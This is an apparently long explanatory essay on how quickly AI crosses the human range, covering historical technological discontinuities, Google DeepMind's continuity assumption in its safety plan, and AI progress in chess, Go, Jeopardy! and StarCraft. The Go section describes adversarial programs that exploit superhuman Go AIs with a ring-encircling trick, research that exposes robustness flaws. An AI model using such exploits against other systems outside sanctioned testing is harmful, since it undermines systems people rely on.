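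Culture complicates the comparison further. Our species has existed for roughly a hundred thousand years, and for about nine-tenths of that time it didn't farm. Most of the gap between what chimpanzees have achieved and the moon landing therefore opened up while brains changed very little. AI Impacts suspects that people owe much of their success to better group intelligence, through innovations such as language, and less to vastly superior individual minds. Bostrom answers that technology is only the immediate cause of human success and that brains are the ultimate one. This is fair, since chimpanzees haven't built up a science however long they have had. But it suggests that the decisive change was becoming good enough at learning from others for knowledge to accumulate. Language models learn from human writing from the start, so Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may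 not act as thresholds for AI.

Human evolution shows that small physical changes can eventually lead to very large differences in what a species can do. But this happened once, under selection for other things, and nobody knows how many similar changes in other animals had no such effect. We also can't use it to convert a difference between brains into months or years of engineering.

### Choosing a history

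The economist Robin Hanson drew a different lesson from the distant past. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Hanson counted perhaps four occasions when growth suddenly became faster: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans two million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. If the pattern held, the next transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. The transition would change the rate of growth without a direct jump in ability.

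Yudkowsky objected that everyone who reasons from past events seems to pick a different set of them. He also doubted that trends produced by human engineers would continue once the engineers themselves ran on faster computers. The second objection applies to any forecast from the history of technology. A larger collection of cases can at least partly address the first, and AI Impacts set out to assemble one.

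### Measuring a jump

When AI Impacts converts a jump into years of earlier progress, it also subtracts the time that the advance really took:

discontinuity in years = (new value − previous value) / earlier progress per year − years since the previous value

Suppose a measure had been rising by two a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. The extra 200 would have taken a hundred years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is a hundred years or more, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

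How early a technology appears to have arrived depends heavily on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If one expects ships to grow exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. By that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years early.

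AI Impacts examined 38 trends across 21 case studies. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. But many of the records were sparse or erratic, and only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
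| *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Telegraph cable of 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Telegraph cable of 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| Non-stop flight of 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | More than 100 |
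| First nuclear weapons | Power of explosives for their weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one jump of this kind. The figure for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for cases that sounded abrupt and asked the public to suggest more, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound. The count could also be too low, since some records cover only a short period and may leave out earlier or later jumps.

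How common such jumps seem also depends on whether they are measured per year or as a share of progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives an average of about one large, robust jump per thousand years of each trend, which implies about a 2% chance of one in any given 20 years. But some of the records run for thousands of years with little change, and most of the jumps came after 1800. Large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of all progress on average. This share is probably the better guide for AI, which has progressed a great deal in a few years, and it suggests that large jumps are unusual but not negligible. AI Impacts had earlier called the base rate "extremely low", but Grace concluded from the fuller study that jumps were more common than that, though still not very common.

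### How thresholds made jumps

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden advance. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time planes had the range, 16 years later, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the top speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped even though planes had become faster gradually.

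This closely resembles the uneven-skills argument. Range was the last missing ability, and a plane's speed couldn't be transferred to a ship, so it couldn't shorten ocean crossings until planes could fly far enough. The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. A missile that coasts for most of its flight can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast, so the first one to cross was bound to be much faster than any bomber. AI Impacts had said it would take the uneven-skills argument more seriously if it had missed a series of such jumps. Two cases are hardly a series, but Grace does raise the question of whether the pattern is common.

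Nuclear weapons also involved a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. But they relied on newly discovered physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 money too, so it is hard to say how much of the jump came from the threshold. The jump was in explosive power for a given weight, and AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

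The choice of measure matters in other cases too. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message. This was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship would have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words. Grace found more jumps in single features of products, such as the size of ships, than in broader measures. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the small and doubtful ones, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. If AI behaves similarly, we would expect more jumps in particular skills than in overall usefulness. The study's only two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress, but Grace notes that two trends is a small sample.

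Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one of the changes coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 superconductor, compared with 0.41 before. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

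### Fifty ordinary technologies

To avoid relying on cases chosen for their abruptness, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities, and read enough about each to judge whether it involved one. Nineteen seemed to have a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the discontinuities were big, equal to 24% of the list. Sempere guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four in 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up.

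This list is a better sample of technology than AI Impacts' collection, but the judgements are rougher. They come from one person, who admits that an interest in discontinuities may have led to seeing too many of them. The list also mixes broad fields with narrow products. A broad field such as robotics has more places where a jump could occur, but in Sempere's data big jumps were equally common in both groups.

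Sempere raised the estimate to about 30% for AI, partly because the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, and said the adjustment was not based on a principled method. The estimate might also apply only while people do the research, which is close to Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson.

### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

In April 2025 Google DeepMind made gradual progress, or "approximate continuity", one of the assumptions of its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Shah and colleagues expect general ability to rise fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as developers put in more computation, data and research effort. If they are right, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and find mistakes before the next one arrives. The plan allows for some surprises, as long as they are rare,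 affect only narrow abilities, and don't take a model from failing at a task to doing it reliably in a single step.

Part of the case for gradual progress rests on AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are uncommon. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because thousands of people working on a problem divide it into many parts. If all the parts have to work together, the others still limit progress after a breakthrough in one. If one part can substitute for another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, which varies less than the individual contributions do.

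They also cite evidence from AI itself. One group of researchers predicted a model's average score on 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth as much computation. Other forecasts, for a tenfold increase in computation, were wrong by up to 20 points. Scores on single tasks are harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. In the two cases they describe, the model was trained with at least roughly ten times as much computation as the previous one. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), ability has now risen predictably with computation and data for six years, although researchers still disagree about whether individual abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how tests measure them.

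Approximate continuity relates ability to inputs and doesn't limit how fast ability grows over months or years. If AI took over much of AI research, the research effort going into each new model could grow so fast that ability shot up. Shah and colleagues think such an acceleration is plausible and would still count it as continuous. The assumption therefore can't be used to predict how long AI will take to cross the human range, and even if it holds, nearly everyone could experience the crossing as sudden.

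Shah and colleagues accept that a radically new approach to AI might break the earlier pattern, and that somebody outside a company might find a way to get much more out of a model already in wide use. They find threshold effects the most convincing argument for future jumps. For example, reasoning might have to reach a certain level of coherence before many new abilities become possible together. They still expect thresholds to matter little, because other technologies also have thresholds but rarely show jumps.

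AI Impacts' cases only partly support that reply, because thresholds helped cause some of the largest jumps in the collection. Those thresholds were easier to anticipate than the ones people propose for AI. Grace notes that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than plane speeds could have forecast the missile's jump, because physics fixes the speed a missile needs to cross an ocean. Nobody has a comparable figure for how coherent an AI's reasoning has to be.

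## Chess and Go: decades inside the human range

AI's longest record of progress through the human range comes from games, where players had ratings before programs played well. Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner level to above the best human player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts from 1957, when the first complete chess program played roughly as well as a beginner, to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902. The highest rating any person had achieved by then was Garry Kasparov's 2851.

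The starting date of 1957 is uncertain because it rests on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another unsourced graph puts a program above beginner level around 1950. The end date is also debatable, since IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997. But a player can win a short match against someone with a higher rating, so AI Impacts used the later date when the ratings crossed. Counting from 1957 to Deep Blue's win would still give 40 years.

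The ratings are on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player rated *A* should score on average, per game against a player rated *B*,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*B* − *A*)/400</sup>)

Ratings of 2902 for Rybka and 2851 for Kasparov imply that Rybka would score about 57 points in a hundred games between them. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which implies a score of 98 points in a hundred games against Magnus Carlsen at his record rating of 2882. These comparisons are approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

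On these figures, programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. Their average pace was nearly the same before and after they passed the best human player.

### Other crossings

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best player, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Near the best player, 1994 | About 38 |
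| Go | Beginner or better, by 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| Poker (limit Texas hold 'em) | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained person | Practised person | 3 |

The draughts figure of at least 33 years is the safer estimate in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). The program Chinook became champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer, so it had shown only that it was close to his level. The poker dates, from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, could be too far apart, because an earlier program, Polaris, had beaten a team of professionals. StarCraft, a video game, took about twenty years, according to AI Impacts, though AI reached only a high professional level in that time.

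ImageNet, the photograph-sorting test, is the exception. The winning program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 16.4% in 2012, when a large neural network entered the contest. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers. In February 2015 another neural network reached 4.94%, slightly better than the 5.1% of a practised person. But the gap between an untrained and a practised person is probably much narrower here than in chess, because everybody can see what is in a photograph. ImageNet's developers attributed most human errors to similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and to categories that people didn't know were on the list. Practice therefore largely means learning a list of a thousand labels, which a computer can easily store.

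Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, took the slow crossings in games as evidence that AI would also need some time to get from the level of the least able workers to that of AI researchers, though she allowed that board games might be similar enough to one another to be exceptions. A reader objected that a chess champion differs from a beginner mainly in training. If so, the chess record measures the distance between an untrained mind and a highly trained one, and people might still be close together in general intelligence, as the narrow-band argument assumes. The objection seems right, but employers also pay for trained skills, and a machine could take decades to pass through the whole range of skill in a profession, whatever the range of raw talent.

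### What speed contributed to chess

A traditional chess program chooses a move by searching a tree. It lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on to a set depth. There it scores each position with a formula, which might count the pieces and check whether the kings are safe. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the move best for them.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means examining about 1.5 million positions. Looking six moves ahead means examining 1.8 billion. Programs avoid much of this work with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found one move that keeps the game level and is now considering a second. As soon as it finds a reply that wins the program's queen, it can reject the second move without checking the other replies. Even so, each additional move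 multiplies the work, and a computer twice as fast searches only a fraction of a move further. Grace put the gain at 30 to 60 Elo points for each doubling of hardware.

IBM gave Deep Blue's top speed as 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's as about three. Deep Blue was therefore about 67 million times faster, a difference of 26 doublings. At Grace's rate, the extra speed was worth between 780 and 1,560 rating points. If Deep Blue was about as strong as Kasparov, the same program at Kasparov's speed would have been rated between 1,300 and 2,100. An average player is rated about 1,500. The rate may not hold over so many doublings, so this estimate is rough. It suggests that Deep Blue crossed much of the upper human range through speed, while evaluating positions far more crudely than Kasparov did.

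Better software contributed more in later years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a post on chess programs and their hardware, tracks the annual leaders of a Swedish rating list. The 2005 leader ran on a 1,200-megahertz chip and the 2020 leader on a 3,600-megahertz one. The newer chip also had eight processing cores and did more in each cycle. If it was fifty times faster overall, that is fewer than six doublings, worth at most about 340 points. The top rating rose by 656 points between 2006 and 2020, so software would account for roughly half or more of the gain.

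The same is true of today's strongest programs. On the best hardware, Stockfish examines over 500 million positions a second, only two and a half times as many as Deep Blue, yet its developers report that it beats any human even on old or cheap computers. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains that Stockfish's scoring formula used to be written by hand but now relies on a small neural network. Version 18, with a redesigned network, gained up to 46 points over version 17, about as much as doubling the hardware would add.

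### Why Go took longer

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly four billion positions, about 2,600 times as many as in chess. Go positions are also harder to score. Counting pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning at chess, but a group of Go stones may be worth a lot or nothing, depending on whether the opponent can capture it fifty moves later.

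Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and thinks programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The early skill levels are informed guesses, because few programs played in tournaments. Programmers later got round the scoring problem with Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays many random games from a position to the end, counts how often each side wins, and spends more of its time on the moves that do well. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this method brought programs to amateur level, but they then stalled below the professionals.

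AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, replaced much of the random play with learned judgement. DeepMind trained one neural network on 30 million positions from games between strong players to suggest promising moves. AlphaGo then played against itself to improve, and a second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. The search only had to follow moves that the first network rated as likely, and the second network could often estimate the result without playing the game out.

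In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by three games to none. That October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing itself and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke.

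### Was AlphaGo a discontinuity?

AI Impacts' study of sudden advances didn't cover Go, so the size of the jump there has to be estimated. Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. In DeepMind's tests in 2015, AlphaGo gave the best rival programs a four-stone start and still won most games. By January 2017 it was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

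A gain of seven stones in under two years is at least five years ahead of the earlier trend. The true lead is larger, because this figure leaves out AlphaGo's gains between its matches with Fan and Lee. It may have been near the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity, but was far less than a century. In January 2015, months before AlphaGo's first match, Grace had described Go programs as not yet superhuman "but getting close".

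Money helps explain the steeper climb. Individuals and small teams had written most earlier Go programs, while DeepMind had belonged to Google since 2014 and could use its specialised chips. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026), who teaches the subject at Cornell, calls AlphaGo's parts "fairly standard pieces", most of them familiar to students on the course.

But hardware can't be the whole explanation, because the version that beat Lee ran on 48 of Google's chips and the much stronger 2017 version ran on four. Later programs also needed far less computing to train. KataGo, a free program, overtook another superhuman program after the equivalent of 513 days' training on a single graphics processor (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Most likely, a better method was already feasible, and a rich company found and developed it some years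 before small teams would have.

Computers' great advantage in speed also came at a different stage than in chess, during preparation rather than the game. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move. A person who examined three positions a second, as IBM said Kasparov did, would get through 540 in three minutes, about a third as many. AlphaZero, the next program in the series, learned both chess and Go by playing itself millions of times, more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

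### Strong play without search

Some chess programs now play very well without looking ahead. DeepMind trained a neural network to imitate Stockfish's evaluations, so it could pick a move from the current position alone. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). This is grandmaster level, but DeepMind's own paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), claims that level only for games against people, and the network remained weaker than Stockfish. Without search, the networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, are stronger than DeepMind's.

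These results show that a program can beat nearly everyone without examining millions of positions during a game, but not that it could have learned to play without search. DeepMind's network imitated evaluations that Stockfish produced by searching, and Leela's networks learned from games in which the program did search. The training took a great deal of calculation, and the finished network can use the result in one step, much as a grandmaster sees a good move at a glance after years of study.

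Go is similar. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays at a level between a top-100 European player and a top professional. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at just 64 positions searched per move.

The best human players are perhaps closer behind than such results suggest. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly but won the other two, the last by 11.5 points, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

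### Beating a superhuman program with bad moves

Shin won by playing well, but Wang and colleagues beat KataGo with a program that loses to ordinary amateurs. They trained it purely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions a move.

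The attacker builds a small living group inside KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. KataGo typically gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning until a move or two before it loses the ring, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. A much weaker online player also claimed success with it, according to a forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

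This makes it harder to call a program "above the best player". Ratings are based on the assumption that if one player beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. Here an amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur in an ordinary game. KataGo is superhuman on average, but in one kind of position it plays worse than a novice who has had a short explanation. Searching more positions helps only a little, because the network misjudges the positions it reaches.

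KataGo's developer began adding examples of the trick to its training in December 2022. The program learned to beat the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained new ones. One used a larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. Another used an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no good reason.

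Tseng and colleagues also trained the attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender learned to beat every attacker it had met. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move, though only 4% when the defender searched 4,096. They also built a Go program on the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to test whether the older type caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of its games to an adapted attacker. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself rarely sees an opponent build such rings.

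KataGo switched to transformer networks in 2026. The analysis service AI Sensei, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect the new design alone to close the gap. In August 2026 Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the top programs by "playing dumb", with messy moves that the program follows until it collapses. Some could do so even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known this.

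## Jeopardy! and StarCraft: fast reactions and full information

In chess and Go the players take turns, so a faster computer can consider more moves but can't move sooner than the rules allow. In the quiz show Jeopardy! and the video game StarCraft II, a player can also gain by acting first. Computers have beaten leading players at both, and each time people argued about whether the machine was more skilled or only faster.

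### How Watson found its answers

On Jeopardy! the host reads a clue, and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may answer it. Players gain the clue's value for a right answer and lose it for a wrong one. In February 2011 IBM's program Watson played a televised two-game match against Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, another champion. Markoff (2011) reported in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* that Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

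Watson couldn't go online during the match. IBM had stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works on it, along with related passages from the web, and put the total at the equivalent of 200 million pages. This stored text was not enough by itself. According to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the program could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues, because most are worded too indirectly.

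Watson first worked out what kind of answer the clue required, such as a city or a chess manoeuvre. It then searched its text and collected several hundred possible answers, which a quick check cut to about a hundred. It searched again for passages supporting each of these, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", Watson found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A program that counted matching words rated Ford and Nixon about equally, but one that analysed the grammar scored Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other programs compared dates or places. Watson combined the scores, using weights learned from old clues, to estimate the probability that each answer was right, and it buzzed only if the highest estimate was high enough.

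An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. The scoring work can be split almost perfectly across processors, so on 2,500 cores Watson took three to five seconds, roughly 1,400 to 2,400 times faster. Without that parallel capacity, it would have been too slow to compete.

Watson's answers had also improved quickly. IBM's previous question-answering program, after four weeks of adaptation, got only 13% of Jeopardy! clues right. By the end of 2008, Watson got 70% right when it answered only the 70% of clues it was most confident about. By 2010, it got about 85% of those right. The winners of ordinary games are typically right on 85% to 95% of the clues they answer. Ferrucci and colleagues describe the progress after some early jumps as "incremental but steady".

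### The buzzer

Contestants may not buzz until the host has finished reading and a light comes on. Anyone who presses too early is locked out for about a quarter of a second. Jennings and Rutter were good at anticipating the light, and sometimes pressed with almost no delay. Watson received each clue as a text file when the words appeared on the screen, then got a signal when the buzzers opened and pressed its own with a mechanical finger, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI crushes humans in second round of Jeopardy*. When its confidence was high, it could press within 10 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can react to a light, so a person could beat it only by anticipating the light. In one round Watson was first to the buzzer on 24 of 30 clues.

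IBM's researchers acknowledged that the buzzer had helped Watson. Jennings, quoted in Information Today, wrote that games between people are more often "won by the fastest thumb than the fastest brain". He thought the match was scrupulously fair, but that without the buzzer Watson "isn't yet good enough to beat top human players", according to Computerwoche's *IBM's Watson edges Harvard students in Jeopardy quiz*. Rutter pointed out that he had beaten Watson to the buzzer a couple of times.

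IBM's own figures give Jennings some support. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) estimates that when Watson and two of the very best champions all tried to buzz, Watson buzzed first about 70% of the time. With equal reactions, it would have been first a third of the time. The paper also estimates that the ten best champions tried to answer 85.5% of clues and were right on 91.5% of those. Watson's figures in 2010 were about 70% and 85%, though IBM kept improving it before the match, so the difference may have narrowed.

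Even with its speed on the buzzer, Watson won only 39 of 55 practice games against strong former champions in autumn 2010. Its skill at betting and choosing clues mattered too. In IBM's simulations, Watson won 50% of games with simple rules for these decisions and 70% with its advanced methods, some of which chose bets by simulating the rest of the game many times. The buzzer's effect could be estimated the same way, by rerunning the simulations with all three players equally likely to buzz in first.

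The match also avoided some of Watson's weaknesses, since IBM and the show's producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound. Watson still answered "Toronto" in a category called U.S. Cities, because it had learned from earlier clues that category titles are an unreliable guide. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told Popular Science that the hardest clues for Watson were about things nobody had written about.

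### AlphaStar's ten wins

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's bases. They act continuously, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own forces. DeepMind's AlphaStar was a group of neural networks that learned first by imitating human games and then by playing one another. Each network could play up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft in two weeks of training.

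In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, first Dario Wünsch (TLO) and then Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), each by five games to none. Wünsch was not playing the race (one of the game's three sides) that he specialises in, but Komincz was.

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute. DeepMind's 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, gave averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, who used rapid-fire keys. AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won because it made better decisions, not because of its clicking speed, reaction time or view of the game.

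In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) checked what the actions were and found differences that the averages hid. MaNa's fastest five seconds in the second game, at a rate of 615 actions a minute, came early, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving any orders. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds, at a rate of 495, came in the battle that probably decided the game. In 15 recorded games between other professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 during combat. AlphaStar's combat peak was never much below 500 in the games it won against MaNa. That rate is about 41 commands in five seconds, all perfectly aimed, compared with 17 to 29 for a professional.

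AlphaStar also saw more of the map at a time. A person sees one screenful in detail and has to move a camera to see the rest, while AlphaStar received a list of every visible unit on the map, with its position and condition. Areas hidden from a human player were hidden from AlphaStar too, but it didn't have to use actions to look around, and it could control fights in several places at once.

Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, but found this surprisingly hard to establish, because it is often unclear which of a player's actions matter, and because one aimed click is harder than ten presses of the same key. A former semi-professional, commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, rejected the complaint about speed, arguing that people's fingers are already fast enough and that the time they need to work out the next move holds them back. The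 player said a professional does this in milliseconds and a novice in seconds, so AlphaStar was much better at the central skill of the game. If that is right, and it may well be, StarCraft is a poor test of the long-term planning that many people hoped it would measure.

### The camera and the public rankings

In January 2019 MaNa won a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. He kept raiding its base from a flying transport. According to another commenter, AlphaStar chased the transport with aircraft that couldn't shoot at flying targets, though it could have built one that was able to.

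One game can't show whether the wide view was responsible for the earlier wins, because several things had changed. The new version had had only half as much training, and networks with that much training had lost 94% of their games against the ones that beat MaNa in December. MaNa had also had five games in which to look for weaknesses. Korzekwa suspected the camera and the short training more than MaNa's discovery, while DeepMind's internal ratings put the camera version almost level with a similar one that saw everything.

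DeepMind then ran a much better test, entering a new version anonymously in the game's public European rankings against players who had agreed to take part in the experiment. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It looked at the game every 370 milliseconds on average and took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw. TLO helped set these limits and judged them very fair, though he was also an author of the paper.

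AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked players with each of the three races. Its best rating was 6,275, just below TLO's rating of about 6,334. Under the researchers' formula, TLO could expect to win about 54 of every 100 games against it.

| Program | Speed and view | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier StarCraft programs | Up to tens of thousands of actions a minute; some saw the whole map | Lost to good amateurs |
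| AlphaStar, December 2018 | Bursts of about 500 a minute in combat; whole map | Beat two professionals 10–0 |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Camera; half the training | Lost one game to MaNa |
| AlphaStar, mid-2019 | At most 22 actions in five seconds; camera | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

Speed alone was not enough, since the earlier programs were far faster than AlphaStar and still lost to amateurs. With human-like limits, AlphaStar was skilled enough to beat nearly everyone, though perhaps not the best professionals. Its ranking also didn't measure how well it would do against someone who played it repeatedly and learned its habits, which is how people found ways to beat superhuman Go programs. Korzekwa watched recordings in which AlphaStar trapped itself inside its base with its own buildings.

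Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. That period starts in 1998, when the original game came out and simple programs could probably already beat a newcomer, and ends with AlphaStar's win over MaNa. Korzekwa bases the starting point on private conversations with people who write such programs. Progress was very uneven, with programs still losing to good amateurs until shortly before AlphaStar. Even so, the 16 people in Korzekwa's informal survey who had a view on the timing had expected a program this strong, on average, only nine months later than it appeared.

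### Taking an advantage away

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much AlphaStar's advantages contributed by training versions that differed only in their limits. AlphaStar was weaker when it had to use a camera, and when its limit on actions was much lower. Surprisingly, raising the limit also made it weaker. The researchers suggest that a faster AlphaStar spent its training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning more varied strategies. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that play before the limits had been "a little bit degenerate", with a single perfectly executed attack often ending the game.

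The effect of limiting a program's actions can depend on whether the program is retrained under the limit. When the researchers varied the action limit of a version that had only imitated people, without retraining it, the limit they had chosen for the public games did not affect its results. Testing without retraining measures how much an existing program relies on its speed, while retraining it under the limit shows how well it could learn to play without that speed.

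A fair test also has to define the human speed limit. Limiting a program's average speed is too generous, because the program can save its actions for the moments that matter. Korzekwa suggests looking for the slowest player who still wins at the highest level. In the professional games studied, the lowest peak speed by a winner during combat was 215 actions a minute. If a program won while staying under that limit, speed could hardly explain the win, although perfect aim still might.

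Such tests don't show what share of a victory came from each advantage. Watson would have been hopeless without its stored text, and might well have lost to Jennings if it had buzzed only as fast as a person. If it needed both, it makes no sense to ask whether it won mostly through memory or speed.

### When nobody sets a limit

Outside games, people who use a machine have little reason to slow it down, and how much its speed helps depends on the work. After the match, IBM planned to turn Watson into an assistant for doctors. A reaction time of 10 milliseconds would not be useful there, because doctors don't compete to press a buzzer first. The stored text would still be useful, and so would the ability to answer in seconds a question that would take one processor two hours.

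In work that rewards acting first or watching many things at once, an unrestricted machine could be much more effective than it appears in a fair contest. AlphaStar's action limit was a layer of software between the network and the game, which a programmer could remove in moments. A machine's speed can therefore become available all at once, even if its judgement took years to develop. The training results suggest that more speed doesn't always help, but the 10–0 score shows how much a fast program can achieve before it is a well-rounded player.

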